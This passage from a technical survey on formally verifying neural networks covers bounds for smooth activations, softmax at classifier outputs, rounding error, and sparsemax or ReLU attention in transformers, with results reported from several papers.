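The chains begin and end on the curve and never decrease, so their outputs stay within the ranges that interval arithmetic gives for the smooth neurons. The next layer's input ranges therefore remain valid without the widening that an ordinary surrogate requires.

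A lower network can also prove some properties with zero margin. The sigmoid is at least 0.5 for inputs between 0 and 2, with equality at 0. The lower chain passes through (0, 0.5) and rises from there, so two segments are enough to prove this property.

In the two bounding networks, as in the output error bound, errors from different neurons cannot cancel. In the example, p₊ is too high and q₋ is too low, and both errors raise the input of the next neuron. But the bounding networks can be tighter than the output error bound because they use the slope of the segment each input falls on.

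#### Activations that decrease

The first inequality above requires a non-decreasing activation, but GELU and SiLU both decrease over part of their domain. For example, GELU falls from about −0.05 at an input of −2 to about −0.17 at −0.75. If the true input is −2 and its upper bound is −0.75, applying GELU to the upper bound gives a value below the true output.

Such a function can often be rewritten using non-decreasing ones. Kofnov and colleagues show how to do this for several operations. For the square, they first compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), then square the result, since squaring is increasing for non-negative numbers. For a product, they use the same identity as the earlier example of a KAN that computes x₁x₂, which leaves only sums and squares. This also handles SiLU.

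GELU has a simpler solution. Its slope is never below about −0.129, so GELU(x) + 0.13x never decreases. The construction can bound this function and then subtract 0.13x, using the upper bound on x to get the lower bound on GELU and the lower bound on x to get the upper bound. The resulting bounds are somewhat looser because the two terms may be evaluated at different values of x.

#### What Kofnov and colleagues computed

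Kofnov and colleagues tested the construction on one smooth network, a small tanh classifier for iris flowers. It had two inputs, the length and width of a sepal, and three hidden layers of 12 neurons. They built bounding networks with 5 and with 10 intervals for each convex or concave part of the tanh curve. With 10 intervals, the plotted bounds for one of the three classes were almost indistinguishable from the smooth network's output.

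This suggests the bounds can be tight for a small network, but it does not test verification. Kofnov and colleagues wanted to bound the probability distribution of a network's output when its inputs are random. They say their method would let Marabou handle smooth networks, but they report no verified property or solving time for the two bounding networks. The example also has only two inputs, so it is weak evidence of how many segments a deeper or wider network would need.

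### Why a low average error is not enough

Fine-tuning and distillation provide no bound on the output error. A low average error on test data cannot replace such a bound, because the largest error over the region can be far above the average.

Suppose a smooth network has one input x between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = 0.2 + σ(3000(x − 0.503)) − σ(3000(x − 0.507)).

The first sigmoid switches on near x = 0.503 and the second cancels it near x = 0.507, so the output is about 0.2 except for a narrow peak of about 1.2 at x = 0.505. Distillation produces a ReLU student that returns 0.2 for every input.

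If the test points are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, none of them falls on the peak. The nearest are 0.50 and 0.51, where the two networks differ by only 0.0001, so the test error is almost zero. A verifier then proves that the student's output never exceeds 0.5, with a margin of 0.3, but the smooth network's output at 0.505 is more than twice the limit.

Random test points would be little better. The smooth network exceeds 0.5 on less than 0.5% of the interval, so a sample of 100 random points would miss the violation about 63% of the time. Even the exact mean squared error over all inputs is only about 0.003, which is below the 0.01 limit that the R4V search described earlier used for accepting students.

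The robot arm is a real example of the same problem, although the error there is between the network and the arm, not between two networks. Pulina and Tacchella estimated the network's typical error at 0.024 metres, and the largest error in their cross-validation was 0.123 metres. But at one input NeVer found, the network predicted 0.484 metres when the correct position was 0.17, an error of 0.314 metres.

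#### What would have to be proved instead

To use a student s as a surrogate, the developer would need to prove that |f(x) − s(x)| ≤ δ for every input x in the region. One way is to test a grid of points and bound how much the error can grow between them. If the difference f − s has a slope of at most L and neighbouring points are a distance d apart, the error anywhere is at most the largest error on the grid plus L·d/2. In the example, L is about 750 and d is 0.01, so L·d/2 is about 3.75, far above the margin of 0.3. Reducing it below the margin would take about 1,250 points. For a network with six inputs, like the one for the robot arm, even 100 points per input would require 10¹² tests.

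The alternative is to use a verifier. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) studies how to check whether two trained networks give similar outputs for the same inputs, and names distillation as one use. When one of the networks is smooth, this check has the same obstacle as verifying any other property of a smooth network. One solution is to build a piecewise-linear surrogate g of the smooth network with error at most δ₁, then use an exact verifier to prove that g and the student s differ by at most δ₂. The smooth network and the student then differ by at most δ₁ + δ₂.

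This is rarely worth the effort for a single property, because the verifier could check the property on g directly. It makes more sense if the student is much smaller than g and the developer wants to verify many properties over the same region. The developer then compares the student with g only once, and each later proof uses only the student. But comparing the two networks may be harder than verifying either one, since a student with a different design has no matching neurons for differential verification to use.

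### Rounding in the deployed network

A proof that transfers to the smooth network can still fail for the program that runs it, because computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation. The same is true of proofs about ReLU networks, which need no surrogate.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that a running network can misclassify an image even when a verifier has ruled this out. Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on 32 images from each of two datasets. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the classifier was robust. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the class and added random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels. They did this for five ways of computing the same convolutions, which gave 320 cases,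 and found a misclassified image in 82 of them.

Jia and Rinard searched for cases with almost no margin, so the figure of 82 doesn't show how often ordinary proofs fail. They warn that requiring an arbitrary small extra margin guarantees nothing. For example, if a network multiplies its scores by a large constant, the rounding errors grow too.

The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. The reordered sum 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software libraries, processors and the number of images processed at once can change the order.

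Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. The classifier was right on 98% of test images in some computing environments and on almost none in others. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of the backdoors. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not solve the problem, because the proof would still describe the real-number network, not the deployed one.

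The transfer rule extends to rounding if we can prove a bound ρ on the difference between the deployed program and the real-number network. The surrogate's margin must then be at least δ + ρ. For a smooth network, ρ must also cover the library's approximation of functions such as the exponential. It is difficult to prove ρ for the precision and order of operations that the deployed program uses. Szász and colleagues note that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds if the program always performs operations in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and rounding rules. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, whose values lie on a grid coarse enough for rounding to remove all numerical error.

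## Softmax at the output of a classifier

The last layer of a classifier usually computes one score per class, the logits z₁, …, z_n. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σⱼ exp(z_j).

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

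No finite set of linear pieces reproduces softmax exactly, but an exact verifier can check many properties of a classifier without modelling softmax. The difficult properties are those that require a single class's probability to be above or below a threshold when there are three or more classes.

### Properties that need no approximation

The exponential function is increasing and all the probabilities share a denominator, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Local robustness depends only on the predicted class. A verifier can therefore drop a final softmax and compare logits, as *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains, and still find an adversarial example if one exists. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes this as common practice in mixed-integer models.

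A constant bound on the ratio of two softmax probabilities is also a linear condition on the logits, because the denominator cancels and leaves p_i/p_k = exp(z_i − z_k). For example, class i is at least ten times as probable as class k exactly when z_i − z_k ≥ ln 10 ≈ 2.30, however many other classes there are.

With two classes, p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)), which is the sigmoid of z₁ − z₂. The probability is at least κ exactly when

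z₁ − z₂ ≥ ln(κ/(1 − κ)).

For κ = 0.9, the first logit must exceed the second by 2.20. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the same conversion for guardrail classifiers, which screen language models for harmful behaviour and produce one probability with a sigmoid.

A developer who can choose the network's design can also define confidence without exponentials. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) gives each class a block of output bits and defines confidence as the winning class's share of all the bits that equal 1. If c_i is the number of 1s for class i, "confidence above κ" means c_i > κ(c₁ + … + c_n), which is linear for any number of classes.

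### Thresholds with three or more classes

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_i) gives

p_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j − z_i)),

so p_i ≥ κ exactly when

Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j − z_i) ≤ (1 − κ)/κ.

The left-hand side is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, so it is convex. If two logit vectors satisfy the inequality, every vector on the line segment between them does too. The logits that give class i a probability of at least κ therefore form a convex set.

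With three classes, the logits that give class 1 a probability below κ do not form a convex set. For example, when κ = 0.5, the logits (0, 0.1, −10) and (0, −10, 0.1) are both in the set because each gives class 1 a probability of 0.475. But their midpoint, (0, −4.95, −4.95), is outside it because it gives class 1 a probability of 0.986.

This matters because a verifier searches for counterexamples. Suppose the property is that the network never gives class i a probability of κ or more on a certain kind of input. The counterexamples then lie in the convex set. Once the solver has fixed the case for every ReLU, it only has to minimise a convex function under linear constraints, which standard methods do efficiently up to a numerical tolerance. A MILP solver can instead enclose the convex set with tangents. If its current solution has differences t_j = z_j − z_i that violate the true inequality,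 it adds the linear constraint

Σ_{j≠i} exp(t_j)·(1 + z_j − z_i − t_j) ≤ (1 − κ)/κ.

This excludes the current solution and keeps every logit vector with p_i ≥ κ.

The opposite property, that class i always has a probability of at least κ, is harder to verify. Its counterexamples lie in the non-convex set, so the solver has to maximise a convex function in each linear case. The maximum is at a corner of the region, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

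The verifier can sometimes avoid this search by using bounds. If it finds an upper limit u_j for each difference z_j − z_i, then p_i is at least 1/(1 + Σ exp(u_j)), as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. The bound is loose when the differences reach their limits at different inputs. On the line between the two logit vectors above, both limits are 0.1 and the bound is 0.31, but the true minimum is 0.475.

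Another bound uses only d, the lead of class i over its strongest rival. The largest of the n − 1 exponentials is exp(−d), so their sum is between exp(−d) and (n − 1)·exp(−d). It follows that

σ(d − ln(n − 1)) ≤ p_i ≤ σ(d).

The lead d, which is the logit of class i minus the largest other logit, is piecewise linear in the logits because max is. A verifier can therefore prove p_i ≥ κ by showing that d is always at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)) + ln(n − 1), and refute it by finding an input where d is below ln(κ/(1 − κ)). With ten classes and κ = 0.9, these thresholds are 4.39 and 2.20. If the smallest value of d lies between them, these tests can't determine whether p_i ≥ 0.9 always holds.

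#### When the logits come from a surrogate

If the hidden layers contain smooth activations, each logit of the surrogate matches the smooth network's only to within some bound δ. Changing the other logits by at most δ multiplies the sum of their exponentials by a factor between exp(−δ) and exp(δ). The log-odds ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)), which equal z_i − ln Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j), therefore change by at most 2δ. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so p_i changes by at most δ/2. Using the log-odds bound directly can give a tighter result. With δ = 0.1, it guarantees that a probability of 0.90 on the surrogate is at least 0.88 on the smooth network.

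### Robustness wherever the network is confident

Local robustness covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. No useful classifier can assign the same class to every two inputs within a distance ε of each other, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, apply this requirement only where the network is confident. If the largest probability at an input x exceeds a threshold κ, every input x′ whose features differ from those of x by no more than fixed tolerances must receive the same class as x. In a fairness version, a sensitive attribute such as gender must differ between the two inputs while the other features stay within their tolerances.

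Since the property compares two runs, the verifier needs two copies of the network with the same weights and separate variables. This squares the worst-case number of cases, from about 33,000 to about a billion for a network with 15 ReLUs. For each class i, the solver searches for a pair of inputs where the first copy predicts i with confidence above κ and the second predicts a different class.

#### The surrogate for softmax

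To express confidence in piecewise-linear form, Athavale and colleagues write p_i as the sigmoid of z_i − ln Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j). They then replace the logarithm with its largest possible value, the maximum of the other logits plus ln(n − 1). This gives the lower bound σ(d − ln(n − 1)) derived above.

The paper prints this bound with ln(n − 1) added, but it should be subtracted. With three equal logits, each class has probability 1/3, so the printed version's value of σ(ln 2) = 2/3 cannot be a lower bound. Subtracting gives σ(−ln 2) = 1/3, which matches the probability exactly. The paper's proof of the error bound is also consistent with the minus sign.

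The remaining sigmoid becomes a chain of 35 segments, fitted with the Remez algorithm for a maximum error of e = 0.005. The seven-segment fit described earlier achieves the same error, so 35 segments are more than this target requires. Marabou, the solver they use, has no if-then construct for choosing a segment. They therefore take the maximum of the lines on the left half of the sigmoid, where the curve bends upwards, and the minimum on the right half. Adding the two halves and subtracting 0.5 gives the whole chain. (The printed formula for the right half swaps the constants 0.5 and 1, so it would always return 1.)

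Subtracting e from the chain ensures that the surrogate's confidence never exceeds the true one. To find how far below it can be, we compare the upper and lower bounds on p_i. The gap σ(d) − σ(d − ln(n − 1)) is largest when exp(−d) = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

This is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. The total error b is this value plus 2e.

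#### The soundness theorem

If the surrogate satisfies the property at the threshold κ − b, the real network satisfies it at κ, because every input with a true confidence above κ has a surrogate confidence above κ − b and so is included in the check.

The argument also holds only if the surrogate predicts the same classes as the network. Athavale and colleagues prove this for inputs where the surrogate's confidence exceeds 1/2, but their soundness proof also applies the result to x′, where the confidence may be lower. This gap is easy to close for the few classes they consider, because each class's surrogate probability rises with its lead over the highest-scoring other class, and only the top class has a positive lead. The surrogate therefore ranks the classes in the same order as the network at any confidence.

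The gap between the threshold being certified and the one the solver has to check on the surrogate grows quickly with the number of classes. To certify three classes at 0.9, the solver has to check the surrogate at about 0.72. For ten classes, it has to check at about 0.39, and many of the counterexamples it finds at that threshold may be irrelevant to the original question.

#### Results on four datasets

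The experiments used fully connected ReLU networks with up to 50 neurons. The networks for three datasets have two outputs each, so the softmax step adds no error beyond that of the sigmoid. These datasets are German Credit (whether an applicant is a good or bad credit risk), Adult (whether someone earns more than $50,000) and Law School (whether a student will pass the bar exam). The network for COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, has three outputs.

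| Network | Accuracy | Robustness result |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 71% | Counterexamples below κ = 0.7, proved above 0.75 |
| Adult | 77% | Proved above 0.5 |
| Law School | 94% | Proved above 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 74% | Proved above 0.5 |

The proofs for the last three took 50 seconds or less. For German Credit, a binary search over κ found the threshold of 0.75 in 45 seconds.

The fairness results were more mixed:

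| Network | Sensitive attribute | κ | Solver's answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 2 h 51 min |

When Athavale and colleagues ran the COMPAS network on the counterexample for ethnicity, the network's true confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969. It is fair at 0.999, but whether it is fair between these values is unknown, including at κ = 0.99, where the solver's counterexample doesn't refute the property.

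A proof of this kind gives little information if the network is rarely confident. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 10 would leave every predicted class unchanged but bring the probabilities closer together. A network that fails the property at a threshold of 0.9 could then pass it without becoming more robust. The threshold is meaningful only if the network's confidence roughly matches how often it is right.

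### Moving the threshold to the logits

When κ is known in advance, the 35 segments are unnecessary. A probability of at least κ requires σ(d) ≥ κ, and therefore

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(κ/(1 − κ)) for every other class j.

Teuber and colleagues use these n − 1 linear inequalities in VeryDiff, the differential verifier described earlier. The inequalities need no binary variables and allow every logit vector that reaches the threshold, so proofs remain sound for κ of at least 1/2. They also allow some vectors below the threshold. In the worst case, all the rival logits are ln(κ/(1 − κ)) below the logit of class i, which gives p_i = κ/(κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ)). The error is κ minus this value.

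The table compares it with the error of the earlier method, leaving out the small contribution from the sigmoid's segments.

| Classes | Athavale, any κ | Teuber, κ = 0.75 | Teuber, κ = 0.9 | Teuber, κ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Teuber and colleagues prove that their error is never larger than the earlier method's and that it approaches zero as κ approaches 1. For three classes and κ = 0.99, their condition excludes everything with a true confidence below 0.98, so it would have ruled out the COMPAS counterexample at 0.969.

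A solver can reduce the error further by adding tangents to the set of confident logits, which is convex. The tangent at the point where all the other classes have equal logits requires the average lead over them to be at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)) + ln(n − 1). For three classes and κ = 0.9, this inequality raises the lowest confidence allowed from 0.82 to 0.88. For ten classes, the increase is only from 0.50 to 0.53, so the solver would have to add more tangents as it finds false counterexamples.

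#### How often the error matters

Teuber and colleagues tested the condition on pairs of networks in which one was a pruned copy of the other, usually with some further training. The property to be verified was that the copy predicts the same class as the original wherever the original's confidence is at least κ.

In the main benchmark, networks classify sprays of particles from CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) into five classes. It has 40 network pairs and 1,600 queries, with thresholds κ from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷ and a limit of ten minutes per query. VeryDiff found true counterexamples for 1,427 queries. In 1,375 of these, the first counterexample it found was true. In another 62 queries, the first was false because the original network's confidence was below κ, but VeryDiff kept searching and found a true one in 52 of them. The loose linear condition therefore rarely prevented a refutation,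 though most of these properties were false to begin with.

VeryDiff proved 77 of the queries, compared with 18 for the general verifier α,β-CROWN. Some of the proofs mean little in practice because, at κ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, they only cover inputs whose winning logit leads by about 16, and there may be few of these.

The networks in a second benchmark classify rice into two varieties, and with only two classes the linear condition is exact. VeryDiff proved 236 of 640 queries for networks that were only pruned, and 347 of 1,152 for networks that were also retrained for five epochs.

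### Larger networks and a weaker property

The two groups then combined their methods in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026), which again addresses whether one network gives the same class to two nearby inputs. They use the linear condition for confidence, and their tool, TwoSafe, applies differential verification to the network's runs on the two inputs.

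For this to work, the description of the inputs has to keep each pair close together. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 and may change by up to 0.1, TwoSafe writes the two values as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b′,

where a, b and b′ each range from −1 to 1. The shared term 0.45a cancels in the difference, which is therefore at most 0.1, and the formulas cover every permitted pair. After the last layer, TwoSafe solves a linear program for each pair of different classes. If it cannot rule out a violation, it halves the range of a, b or b′ and tries again.

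Athavale and colleagues also introduce a weaker, symmetric property, which a change of class violates only if the network is confident at both inputs. Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a picture shows a dog, and a small change to the picture makes the classifier 60% sure that it shows a cat. With κ = 0.8, this violates the original property but not the symmetric one. The weaker guarantee is enough if a person reviews every prediction with confidence below κ.

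The table gives results for a permitted change of 0.001 per feature and a time limit of two hours. ACAS Xu is the collision-avoidance system from earlier sections, and HAR recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings.

| Network | ReLUs | Classes | κ | 2024 method | TwoSafe, original property | TwoSafe, symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 7 | 2 | 0.6 | Proved, 2.2 s | Proved, 1.3 s | Proved, 2.0 s |
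| LHC | 80 | 5 | 0.9 | False counterexample | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| LHC | 80 | 5 | 0.99 | Timeout | Proved, 2.4 s | Proved, 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.7 | Timeout | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.99 | Timeout | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 500 | 6 | 0.9 | Out of memory | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 9.8 s |

Athavale and colleagues blame the false counterexamples on the older softmax approximation. They put its error at up to 0.40 for five classes, but the formula gives 0.33. The smaller error is still enough to explain the LHC result, because certifying κ = 0.9 requires a check at about 0.56. The timeouts and the memory failure result more from running two separate copies of a larger network in Marabou, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the better softmax condition.

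TwoSafe proved the symmetric property in two harder cases where it did not settle the original one. On the LHC network at κ = 0.8, the proof took 58 seconds, while the original property timed out. On HAR at κ = 0.9, with a permitted change of 0.01 (1/200 of each sensor's range), the proof took 11 seconds. At κ = 0.6, TwoSafe found a true counterexample to the symmetric property.

The ACAS Xu proofs may be vacuous. Athavale and colleagues checked whether each network reaches the required confidence anywhere in the input region, and found such inputs for every benchmark except ACAS Xu. If ACAS Xu has no such inputs, the property holds regardless of which classes the network predicts.

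## Softmax inside attention

Transformers are networks built around attention, which lets each part of the input draw on the others. The parts, called tokens, may be pieces of words, patches of an image or moments in a recording. For each token i, an attention head computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, each of which is an affine function of the token's current representation. The head then compares the token's query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

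s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d,  w_ij = softmax(s_i)_j,  o_i = Σⱼ w_ij·v_j,

where d is the length of the query vectors and s_i is the row of scores for token i.

At the output of a classifier, a verifier can often drop softmax because only the order of the logits matters. Inside attention, the weights multiply the values, so their exact sizes affect the rest of the computation. Suppose a row has scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, and the corresponding values are −1, 1 and 2. Softmax gives weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, and the output is 0.06. Raising the first score to 2.0 leaves the order unchanged but moves the output to −0.44, which would switch a ReLU applied to it from active to inactive.

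Attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the input. Replacing softmax with a piecewise-linear function removes the exponentials but not these products.

### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. Given a vector of scores z, sparsemax returns the closest vector p whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1:

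sparsemax(z) = argmin over p of ‖p − z‖².

The solution subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, so p_i = max(0, z_i − τ). To find τ:

1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest, z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ z₍K₎.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k·z₍k₎ > z₍₁₎ + … + z₍k₎.
3. Set τ = (z₍₁₎ + … + z₍k₎ − 1)/k.

For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, the test in step 2 compares 2 with 1 for k = 1, 2.2 with 1.6 for k = 2, and −0.5 with 1.1 for k = 3. The largest k that passes is 2, so τ = (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3 and the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0), compared with (0.53, 0.35, 0.12) for softmax. With the values above, the attention output is −0.4, compared with 0.06 for softmax.

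Once the solver fixes which tokens have non-zero weights, the threshold τ and the weights are linear functions of those tokens' scores. A row of K scores has 2ᴷ − 1 possible sets of such tokens, or 1,023 for ten tokens. With two scores, sparsemax is a hard-sigmoid of their difference t, clip(t/2 + 1/2, 0, 1). It differs from the sigmoid by up to 0.27, at t = ±1, which is too much to replace softmax with sparsemax without retraining.

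Sparsemax can be harder to train than softmax because a token with zero weight sends no gradient back through its score, much like an inactive ReLU. Martins and Astudillo nevertheless found that it performed similarly to softmax when they tested it in attention on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Encoding a sparsemax transformer

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng et al., 2022) encodes a whole sparsemax transformer for the solver Gurobi. Its constraints reproduce the algorithm above for each row u of K attention scores.

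**Sorting.** A K × K matrix P of binary variables has exactly one 1 in each row and each column, so Pu contains the scores in some order. The constraints û = Pu and û₁ ≥ û₂ ≥ … ≥ û_K make that order descending.

The encoding selects the support, which is the set of tokens with non-zero weights. For each k, it defines ρ_k = 1 + kû_k − (û₁ + … + û_k) and a binary variable ζ_k that must equal 1 exactly when ρ_k is positive. In the example, ρ is (1, 0.6, −1.6) and ζ is (1, 1, 0), so the support has s = 2 tokens.

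The constraint s·τ = û₁ + … + û_s − 1 determines the threshold τ, and each weight is max(u_i − τ, 0).

To make ζ_k follow the sign of ρ_k, Liao and colleagues use big-M constraints with a small constant η = 0.000001. These constraints exclude inputs for which ρ_k lies strictly between 0 and η, because they allow neither value of ζ_k there. The gap is tiny, but an exact verifier should not have one, and setting η to zero would close it. At ρ_k = 0, either value of ζ_k is correct, because including or excluding the kth token gives the same threshold.

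The permutation matrices are expensive. The experiment below used ten tokens and two heads, which gives 20 rows of ten scores. A separate matrix for each row would take 2,000 binary variables, out of about 2,500 in the whole problem. A smaller encoding follows from Martins and Astudillo's proof that only one τ makes the weights add up to 1. The solver can treat τ as an unknown and require

p_i = ReLU(u_i − τ) for every i, and p₁ + … + p_K = 1.

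This needs no sorting and only one binary variable per score, 200 in total. It is also linear once the solver has fixed the ReLUs, whereas the sorted version multiplies s by τ.

To avoid layer normalisation's division by the standard deviation of a token's features, Liao and colleagues train with a linearised version:

LN(v)_i = w_i(v_i − mean(v)) + b_i.

This is affine, so it adds no cases.

#### Why the problem is still quadratic

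The queries and keys both depend on the input, so each score contains products of variables. For example, if a token is a single number x and its query and key both equal x, its score against itself is x². The attention weights then multiply the values, which also depend on the input. As with hard-swish and gated layers, the result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained problem, not a MILP.

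Liao and colleagues limit the number of such products by letting only the last of the ten tokens vary, so most of the queries, keys and values in the first attention layer are fixed. The only query–key products there that remain quadratic, with both factors varying, are those between the last token's query and its own key.

#### The lane-departure experiment

The test networks use drone recordings of German motorways to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane. Each input covers one second of driving in ten steps, with 14 features per step, such as speed, acceleration and distance from the lane's centre. Each network predicts the direction of the departure (none, left or right) and its time, up to one second ahead. A predicted time counts as correct if it is within 0.1 seconds of the true time.

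The table gives accuracy in percent for networks with linearised layer normalisation. In the plain networks, a small fully connected block replaces attention, which keeps the number of parameters similar.

| Network | Direction, 1 layer | Time, 1 layer | Direction, 2 layers | Time, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax transformer | 98.31 | 88.46 | 98.52 | 91.39 |
| Softmax transformer | 97.95 | 87.56 | 98.61 | 91.52 |
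| Plain ReLU network | 97.46 | 83.55 | 97.89 | 85.04 |

Sparsemax performed almost as well as softmax here. With standard normalisation or none, its accuracy on direction was also within 0.2 points of softmax's. Liao and colleagues report the best result for each design without a spread, so the small differences, whichever design they favour, may be noise.

They verified only the one-layer sparsemax transformer. The networks in the study have about 1,600 neurons, and the encoded problem has roughly 4,000 linear and 700 quadratic constraints. Two methods made it faster to solve. One computes bounds on each attention weight. A weight rises with its own score and falls with the others, so its minimum over a box of scores occurs when its own score is lowest and all the others are highest. The other first searches for a counterexample very close to the original input, then moves outwards in steps.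 The table shows solving times in seconds for five inputs, with 18 processor threads and a one-hour limit.

| Method | Mean | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,367 | 90 | 3,602 (limit) |
| Bounds on the weights | 950 | 127 | 2,937 |
| Bounds and outward search | 223 | 60 | 644 |

Nearly four minutes per input is a long time for such a small network when only one of the ten time steps could vary.

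The transformers were less robust than the plain ReLU networks despite their higher accuracy. Liao and colleagues first compared the smallest change that altered each network's prediction on 60 inputs. The transformer withstood a larger change on 26 inputs and the plain network on 32, with two ties, a difference too small to settle which is more robust. In a larger test, with five networks of each kind and 20 inputs per network, the plain networks were robust to every change of total size up to 0.01 in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. Liao and colleagues did not verify the softmax transformers, so the results don't show whether sparsemax or attention in general is responsible.

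### Sparsemax in a language model

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, replaced softmax with sparsemax at the scale of GPT-2 small, which raised the loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.197. This increase is about the same as the larger increases from replacing SiLU with ReLU in the language models described earlier.

The same study also tested replacements for GELU and layer normalisation, two other obstacles from earlier sections. Also replacing GELU with leaky ReLU left this model's loss unchanged at 3.197. Somani then removed all 25 layer normalisations by gradually replacing each measured standard deviation with a fixed number over 5,000 further training steps, which turns the normalisation into an affine map. This raised the loss by only 0.009. Together, the study's changes remove the exponentials, the curved activations and the divisions, and raise the loss by 0.07. Each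 figure comes from a single run.

Even then, the products between queries and keys and between weights and values made a direct exact encoding intractable, because each token's vector has 768 entries. Somani therefore replaced two of the 144 attention heads with "program heads", which choose tokens by a fixed rule based on their identity and position. For a given text, the attention weights of such a head are constants, so its output is linear in the values. After brief retraining of these heads, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 25.6, up from 24.7.

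With one of these heads, Somani verified a small circuit inside the model that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts and took 67 seconds. It also shows that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the circuit's final internal vector. The proof does not cover other prompts or the language model as a whole.

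### ReLU attention

A simpler replacement applies ReLU to each score separately. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, use the weights

w_ij = ReLU(s_ij)/L,

where L is the number of tokens. For the scores 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, this gives (0.33, 0.20, 0). The weights no longer have to add up to 1, and adding the same number to every score can change them. Since L is fixed for inputs of a given length, a verifier needs one ordinary ReLU per score and no threshold τ.

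Earlier attempts to replace softmax with ReLU lost accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues found that dividing by the sequence length L mostly solves this. Softmax weights average 1/L, and the division keeps ReLU weights at a similar size at the start of training, so the other training settings can stay the same. On small to large vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k, scaled ReLU approached or matched the accuracy of softmax for the same amount of computing. *Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) reports similar results for scaled ReLU. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 80.0% on the vision transformer DeiT-S and rose from 80.1% to 80.2% on another, Swin-T.

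In language models, ReLU attention does well only on texts no longer than those used in training. In *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then measured the loss on longer texts.

| Attention | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
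| Softmax | 3.191 | 4.166 | 5.451 | 6.282 |
| ReLU divided by L | 3.214 | 6.266 | 8.498 | 10.346 |
| ReLU divided by the sum of its outputs | 3.201 | 4.519 | 5.692 | 6.456 |

Dividing by L worsens the result by only 0.023 at the training length. The version in the last row works much better on longer texts, but it divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so its weights are not piecewise linear. Gao and colleagues suggest that distant tokens tend to get negative scores, which ReLU turns into zero weights with no gradient, so the model doesn't learn to use them. This weakness matters less for exact verification, which usually concerns short inputs of a fixed length.

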